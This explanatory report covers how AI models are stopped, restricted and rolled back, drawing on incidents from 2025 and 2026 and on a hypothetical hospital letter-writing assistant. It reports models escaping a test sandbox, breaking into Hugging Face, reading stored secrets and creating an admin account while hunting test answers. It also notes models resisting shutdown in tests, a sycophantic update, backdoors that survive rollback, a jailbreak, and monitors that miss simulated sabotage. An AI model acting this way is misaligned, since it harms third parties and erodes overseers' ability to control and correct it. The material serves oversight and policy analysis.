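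At the network level, a victim can act without the developer's help. The hospital's own IT staff could cut the assistant off from patients' records in minutes. But a narrow block fails if the agent has another route, and a wide one can interrupt unrelated services.

Disconnecting a single chip would probably have little effect on a hosted model, because the host normally runs many copies and can move the work elsewhere. Disconnecting enough chips to stop the model would also stop other customers' work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips among possible data-centre controls, together with limits on the connections between chips. These limits could keep chips from working together on a very large model while leaving them usable for smaller jobs. Some proposals would go further and make chips stop working without a valid licence.

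Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, consider cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find out where the AI system was running. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cut against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. A minor fault presumably wouldn't justify blacking out a data centre, and a more capable system might already have copied itself elsewhere.

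The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator noticing. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop the criminal. Stopping the agent may require organisations that have never worked together to take several broader measures at once. Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The hospital and its supplier would be wise to write down the names and telephone numbers in advance.

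### Graduated responses

Stopping a model for everyone can do more harm than the original fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set out a range of measures that a developer can match to the danger. They call these "deployment corrections", and they took much of the list from earlier work on safety controls by Shevlane and others. There are five groups:

- **User-based restrictions:** blocking particular users, or admitting only those on an approved list.
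- **Access frequency limits:** capping the number of prompts, automated calls, users or applications.
- **Capability or feature restrictions:** filtering dangerous outputs, reducing how much text the model can take into account, or preventing it from setting itself new tasks.
- **Use-case restrictions:** forbidding high-stakes uses, or removing tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** withdrawing the model, powering off its computers, or destroying it.

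*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes these measures as a spectrum and adds that developers can combine them. Each measure suits a different problem, so a developer doesn't have to work through them in order. Suppose the hospital group's assistant drafts 1,000 letters an hour and puts a wrong dose in one out of every 200, which makes five dangerous letters an hour. Capping the assistant at 100 letters an hour reduces this to one every two hours and gives doctors more time to check each letter. A cap would be much less useful against a model that gives out instructions for a biological weapon, since one answer may be enough, so a filter or a shutdown makes more sense in that case.

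A list of approved users lets a developer keep the most important services running while it restricts everyone else, as long as attackers can't break into the approved accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional examples, people use a model's agents for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The developer limits prompts per hour but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies. In another example, the developer removes all access because attackers have learned to defeat the model's filters and could probably break into approved accounts too.

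Some restrictions can start automatically. This suits failures that spread faster than people can react, and makes it harder for a company to ignore its own thresholds. But an automatic system reacts only to what its designers anticipated, and a false alarm can cut off people who depend on the service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend also keeping manual controls, for problems that the monitoring misses and for decisions that need careful thought.

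Full withdrawal becomes harder as more people build on a model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many services depended on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or energy companies rely on could cause deaths. The developer would also lose money and perhaps customers, so a cautious company could fall behind careless competitors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to offset this disadvantage. A government can also force the decision, as the US government did with two models in June 2026.

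Preparation makes restricting a model less disruptive. The developer can agree with its customers in advance that it may restrict the model, and help them arrange a fallback, such as a less capable system or human staff. If the hospital's fallback is for doctors to write the letters themselves, somebody has to make sure that they have the time and still know how.

A developer can withdraw a model and restore it later. Destroying the weights makes the shutdown permanent, but it also destroys evidence about what went wrong. Encrypting the weights and limiting who can decrypt them keeps the model out of use while preserving it for investigators.

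### How a rollback works

Users lose less in a rollback than in a shutdown because they still have a model to use. The operator keeps a copy of the old version, redirects requests to it, checks how it behaves, and then restores the services that depend on it.

The copy has to include the system prompt, filters, tools and serving code as well as the weights, because the assistant's letters depend on all of them and a change to any one may have caused the fault. If the supplier restores the old weights but leaves the new system prompt in place, it will be running a combination that nobody has tested. The supplier should save each release as a complete set and store it where nobody who can alter the current version can also alter the saved one.

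Redirecting requests to the old version can take minutes if it is still loaded on enough computers, and much longer if it isn't. Some operators prefer to move a small share of users first and watch for problems. That is safer for the service as a whole, but everyone else keeps using the faulty version in the meantime. If the fault could hurt patients, the supplier would do better to pause the assistant and move everyone once the old version is ready.

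After a rollback, the operator can check the older version by repeating the requests that went wrong. OpenAI ran a similar check on an unreleased model that it had repaired rather than rolled back. The model was designed to work on its own for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it got around security restrictions during limited internal use, and the company paused access. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access.

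Each case needs more than one replay, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If a fault appears in 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 replays will show it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It takes 59 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

Restoring the other services is the least predictable part. The hospital's records system may require a format that only the newer version produces, and the assistant may have left some tasks half finished. A rollback also doesn't correct letters the faulty version has already written. Doctors will have to find and check these, which is much easier if the supplier has recorded which version wrote each letter.

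OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was a fairly simple case because the company controlled every copy, but some people still used the faulty version for about four days. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and began the rollback on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company finished the rollback overnight for free users and expected to finish it for paying users later on 29 April.

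That rollback was easier than one prompted by a backdoor would be. Ordinary users could see that something was wrong, and OpenAI knew how the earlier version behaved because the public had been using it until days before. The cause was also recent. The Decoder writes that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings in training, so going back to a version from before that change removed the problem.

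### A rollback that made the losses worse

In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, tried to fix a software fault by removing new code and made the fault worse. The software did not use AI, but the operator of an AI service could easily make the same mistake.

Knight used an automated router to break large orders for shares into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* describes an old function in this router, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A flag (a marker attached to an order) could still activate it. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for the router that reused the same flag for a different purpose.

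A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. The flag activated the new function on the seven updated servers but activated Power Peg on the eighth. The old function should have stopped sending child orders once it filled the parent order. But according to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had moved the feature that kept count and never retested the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders.

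Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Orders carrying the flag kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight ended up with nearly $7 billion of unwanted trades and lost nearly half a billion dollars. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

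Knight's staff reversed the code but not the flagged orders that went with it. They could have stopped the router completely, or blocked the flagged orders before changing anything. Among other failings, the SEC found that Knight lacked procedures for orderly code releases and for guiding employees during an incident, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Under that kind of pressure, people are likely to undo the most recent change. This is often right, but it assumes that the previous version is safe under current conditions. Knight's old code had been harmless only because nothing was activating it.

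### How OpenAI stopped its own models in July 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left out safeguards that it uses with customers. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the breach to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and the immediate consequences were limited.

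This was an internal test, not a service that customers were using, but it shows how difficult it can be to stop a group of agents quickly. OpenAI published a timeline in its technical report on the incident:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | While repairing a shared internal service after an outage, staff notice unusual activity and open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | Staff bring a rebuilt copy of the service online |
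| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the outside internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Staff delete an administrator account that an agent created |

The 6 July rebuild reset the service but failed within two days. It closed the weakness that the agents had used to gain control, but they kept working and got out through a different flaw. As at Knight, the staff restored one part of the system while the cause of the trouble was still active in another.

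Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure, and announced the attack on 16 July. It could not stop the models, because they were running at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff began stopping them three days after the announcement, and five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's cloud systems. The alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and staff only later connected it with the hacking test. They may therefore have spent much of the delay working out what to stop.

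Stopping the runs did not undo what the agents had done. The administrator account existed for another seven hours, and anyone with its password could presumably have used it.

Afterwards OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much wider pause. In its research clusters, the company stopped all frontier model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one at a time before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, a significant number of runs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting for more secure environments.

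### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also changed how its staff must respond to alerts. Automated monitors now examine the models' internal activity, written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, such as a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

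Under this rule, a run stops unless somebody shows that it is safe. Staff may otherwise let an expensive run continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a false alarm is much less damaging than another breach, and the team can restart a paused run.

The two 30-minute periods are separate, so an hour can pass before anyone pauses anything, even if everything works as planned. That would still have been much faster than the response on 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate was made in hindsight and assumes the team would have understood the page. The team had already noticed unusual activity on 5 July but did not prevent the breach.

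The rule also covers less than its wording might suggest. In August OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. The rule covers watching and pausing powerful models inside the company, and doesn't commit OpenAI to shutting down ChatGPT within half an hour of a complaint.

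Staff still have to act when they are paged. OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short time, and on tools that halt every run of a certain type across the company. It has also promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Clear authority matters because staff may disagree about what kind of problem they have. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the breach mainly as a security matter. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks, which is a problem for the people who train them as well as for the security team.

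OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored, although the figure varies a lot. A hospital supplier could not easily afford the same system, and if it rents its model from another company, it may not have access to the internal activity that the first monitors use.

### Developers' rules for models about accepting shutdown

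Staff can stop a hosted model without its cooperation because they control the computers it runs on. But an agent may have access to the systems that people would use to stop it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found that the agents were intent on solving the test, and its timeline records no attempt to prevent a shutdown. The same access could have helped an agent that was trying to prevent one.

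Developers therefore also try to train models to accept being stopped. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists self-preservation and evading shutdown among the goals a model must not pursue for their own sake. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly but may not resist through deception or sabotage. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

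Under all three documents, a model should behave in nearly the same way when a person with the right authority gives the order. Anthropic's differs mostly in how much it allows the model to disagree. Microsoft had not used its draft in training when it published it, so the draft describes how the company wants its models to behave rather than how they do. Researchers have sometimes seen models resist shutdown in tests, so written rules can't replace controls that work even if the model resists.

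### What shutdown and rollback cannot do

An operator can respond only to problems it notices. Axios reports that the monitors Anthropic used to look for sabotage by its own models missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials of a test. They caught eight every time and the other 12 only in some trials. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the results don't measure how often the monitors would miss a real one. But if monitors do miss an attack, the operator may never start a shutdown, however fast its procedure is.

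None of these measures works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework. Nor do they work on stolen or leaked copies of a hosted model. If the developer shuts down its own service, its customers lose access but those copies keep working. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control of access to their models and to be careful about business partners who hold copies of the weights.

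A rollback also fails if the earlier version contains the same fault. Suppose an attacker poisoned the web text used to pretrain the foundation model, and the hospital's supplier has since released three versions of its assistant, all based on that model. Going back from the third version to the first changes the medical fine-tuning but probably leaves the backdoor in place. If the attacker instead poisoned medical letters that the supplier added to the training data for the third version, going back to the second would remove the backdoor.

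The supplier therefore has to know when the backdoor entered the model, and it usually won't. If a test finds the trigger, the supplier can try the trigger on every version it has kept and look for the first one that responds. But an earlier version may contain the backdoor without responding, because Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor from pretraining may hardly work until after fine-tuning. The "full market removal" described by O'Brien and colleagues can include earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. If the supplier can't find a version that it has good reason to trust, the hospital needs a model with a different origin, or doctors who can write the letters until one is ready.

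## What happened when the US government had two models withdrawn in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every customer that evening. The government lifted the order 18 days later. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

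### From Amazon's test to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the models to defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about Fable's release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

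Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to give information about cyberattacks. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on a call with White House officials about another subject, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials about Fable that evening or the next morning.

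Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

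Anthropic completed the shutdown less than five hours after the written order. It announced the shutdown while carrying it out, so customers had no time to prepare. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5.

Anthropic could act this quickly because it hosted the models and chose to obey an order it disagreed with. It needed other companies' help to cut off access on their clouds. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The order would have worked less well against a developer that refused or an open-weight model.

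All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of its less powerful models, so many customers could switch to a weaker model instead of losing the service completely. Anthropic made no exception for the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. Some of them had received an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April and presumably kept it, since the order named only the two new models.

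### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order covered any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Under the export rules, this means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer working in California on a temporary visa would count, even if they worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic could block connections from particular countries, but a user's location does not show their citizenship. The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Leaving the models on while it built an identity check would have risked breaking the order with every request from an unchecked user.

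Many requests also come through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee may use a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. If the hospital's assistant had used Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen only the supplier's account, not the doctors' nationalities, and the supplier might not have known them either.

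Anthropic might have been able to keep a few American customers connected if those customers could vouch for every user, but it had only hours to arrange this, and the order carried criminal penalties for mistakes. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

The order would have been easier to apply if it had named approved organisations instead of excluding people by nationality. The government took that approach two weeks later, when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees, which gave Anthropic a list of customers it could check.

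### The letter and its legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

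Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the requirement would last "until further notice", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter named this type of risk, but it gave no factual basis for the restrictions and did not say what repair would be enough.

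Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the second concern has some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but calls it unprecedented to use the rule to restrict every foreign person in the world.

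It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. That rule could cover a foreign employee who has access to the model's weights. An ordinary customer only sends a prompt and receives an answer, and the weights stay on the host's computers.

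BIS had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

The government could reply that access might let a foreign company extract part of the technology through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

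Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers better than blocking every use of the model. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

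### The government's case

Officials say they first asked for a voluntary withdrawal. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. He wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks described the order as a reluctant step.

According to Politico's report, reposted as *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Officials who thought the danger was immediate may have taken this as a refusal.

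Their concern went beyond the answers Amazon had obtained. Fable 5 had the hacking abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and Anthropic had said those abilities were too dangerous for general release. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable. On this view, even a limited jailbreak was a reason to withdraw Fable while experts checked whether a more serious one was possible.

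Trust had also suffered before Fable's release. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the firm quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the public release.

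*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, citing one unnamed source. Nolan notes that the evidence for it was unclear, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the suspicion with the company.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In its first statement, it said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws Anthropic had seen were minor and already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

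The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a much less capable Anthropic model. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did not deprive attackers of anything they had gained from Amazon's technique.

Outside experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn.

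But Anthropic's comparison covers only what this jailbreak produced, so it cannot rule out a more serious one. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said that nobody had found one for Fable in thousands of hours of testing, but it expects that somebody eventually will. The government published no evidence that the known jailbreak led any further. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of this jailbreak, although most of it comes from Anthropic. It does not establish how much risk a government should accept from a model like Fable.

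Anthropic also objected to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair procedure set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, because no company could prevent every such jailbreak. Some critics saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that it was.

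### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, but they had not reached an agreement by 16 June. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But later, in an interview published on 19 June, President Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

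Customers regained access in stages:

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them |
| From 1 July | General public, with stricter safeguards | Approved US organisations at first |

The first change came in a letter from Lutnick on 26 June. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, since the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, which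 helped the company work on the problem.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and the company said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

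In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to check requests to Fable, and says it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and these go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

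It is not clear which of these changes persuaded the government. On the night of the order, an official said the model must stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). That condition had little to do with repairing Fable. Without a published standard, another developer cannot tell what it must do to get a similar order lifted.

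Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. No such scale existed when the government acted, so the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding was serious.

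Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5, even though the export order no longer applied. Anthropic still coordinated with the government over who could have it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about three months for access, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

### Who checked the decision

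Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the decision to send the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter without their formal agreement.

Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials could still have thought the remaining risk too high, but they have not published their evaluation.

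Four members of the House had asked for such evidence on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They cited a provision of the 2018 act that they said required interagency review and public notice.

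On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, ending most of what the customer had asked the court to stop. A lawsuit may therefore be too slow to help a company that loses a model for two or three weeks.

The order also affected companies that had not received it. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary system for developers to share powerful models with the government before release, and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* argues that the Anthropic letter made this system coercive in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told the July hearing that companies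 now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary route.

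## Can a supplier switch off a model running on a customer's own network?

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it or its cloud partners hosted them. A supplier can't switch off a copy on a customer's isolated network unless the customer has left it some means of access. But it can refuse to supply newer versions, and before handing over a model it has a large influence on how the model will behave. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have been arguing about these powers in court since March 2026.

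### The claim and the sworn reply

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon used Claude to analyse data, write memos and help generate battle plans, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which shut it out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts.

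Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, made the government's technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Government lawyers made the same claim in a filing quoted in AFP's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026), saying Anthropic might act "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that its red lines were being crossed. But in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two resulting cases, found nothing in the government's record that explained how Anthropic could do this.

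Anthropic replied with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who denied that the company had "any back door or remote 'kill switch'". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that the company's staff cannot log into a Department system to change or disable a running model. It calls the deployed model "static", meaning that the model does not change on its own and Anthropic cannot push changes to it. Anthropic also has no access to the tools that monitor the model.

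The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in the next declaration in the same case, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that the threat was a "poisoned" update.

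The Northern District of California treated Anthropic's account of its access as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against it. That does not imply that an independent expert inspected the network, and the main witness works for Anthropic. But the Department and its contractors were well placed to find a remote connection, and the government had a strong reason to tell the judge about one. Anthropic's account is therefore probably accurate for these systems.

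### What isolation and customer approval prevent

The dispute involves four different powers, and a customer needs different protection against each.

| Supplier's power | Does isolating the network prevent it? | Does customer approval of new versions prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a running copy | Yes, unless the customer gives the supplier's staff or software access | No; approval concerns only what the customer installs |
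| Changing the model through an update | It prevents remote changes, but not changes in a version the customer installs | Yes, if the customer rejects the harmful version |
| Withholding future updates | No | No |
| Shaping the model's behaviour before delivery | No | Only if testing reveals the behaviour |

To stop a running copy, a supplier needs a connection to the machine and permission to give it commands. Anthropic's part in deploying Claude on the Department's systems ends when it provides the model to the Department or a main contractor. Anthropic engineers with security clearances may be an exception. According to Anthropic, a later declaration by Michael listed ways the company could still affect its models after delivery, and mentioned these engineers. Anthropic answered that only the Department could give them access, and that they would work under the Department's supervision.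 An engineer with the right account could presumably stop a model, but the Department can prevent that by not granting the account.

Customers can stop using a model without the supplier's help. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration immediately suspended Claude on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. The federal personnel office blocked access, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. The company that runs the computers may also be able to stop a model. The Department uses Claude through Anthropic's partners, so it still has to trust them even if Anthropic has no access.

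The hospital group would not get the same protection just by running a model on its own machines. If the software checks every morning that the licence is valid, the supplier can stop the assistant by refusing to confirm it. A remote support account or automatic updates would also give the supplier access to the system. The group could look for such dependencies by disconnecting a test copy from the internet for a few weeks to see whether it keeps working, but this would miss a licence that expires next year.

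### Updates

Using a deployed model does not change its weights, so new training data can affect the Department only through a new model. The old model may become outdated, but it does not gradually change. Michael's memo also warned of "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but that warning rests on a misunderstanding of how the deployed model works.

The Northern District of California accepted that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Department and outside cloud providers test the new model before the Department approves it for use. Anthropic therefore can't use an update to change Claude in the middle of an operation unless the Department chooses to install one then. This process is much safer than the automatic updates that exposed many LiteLLM users.

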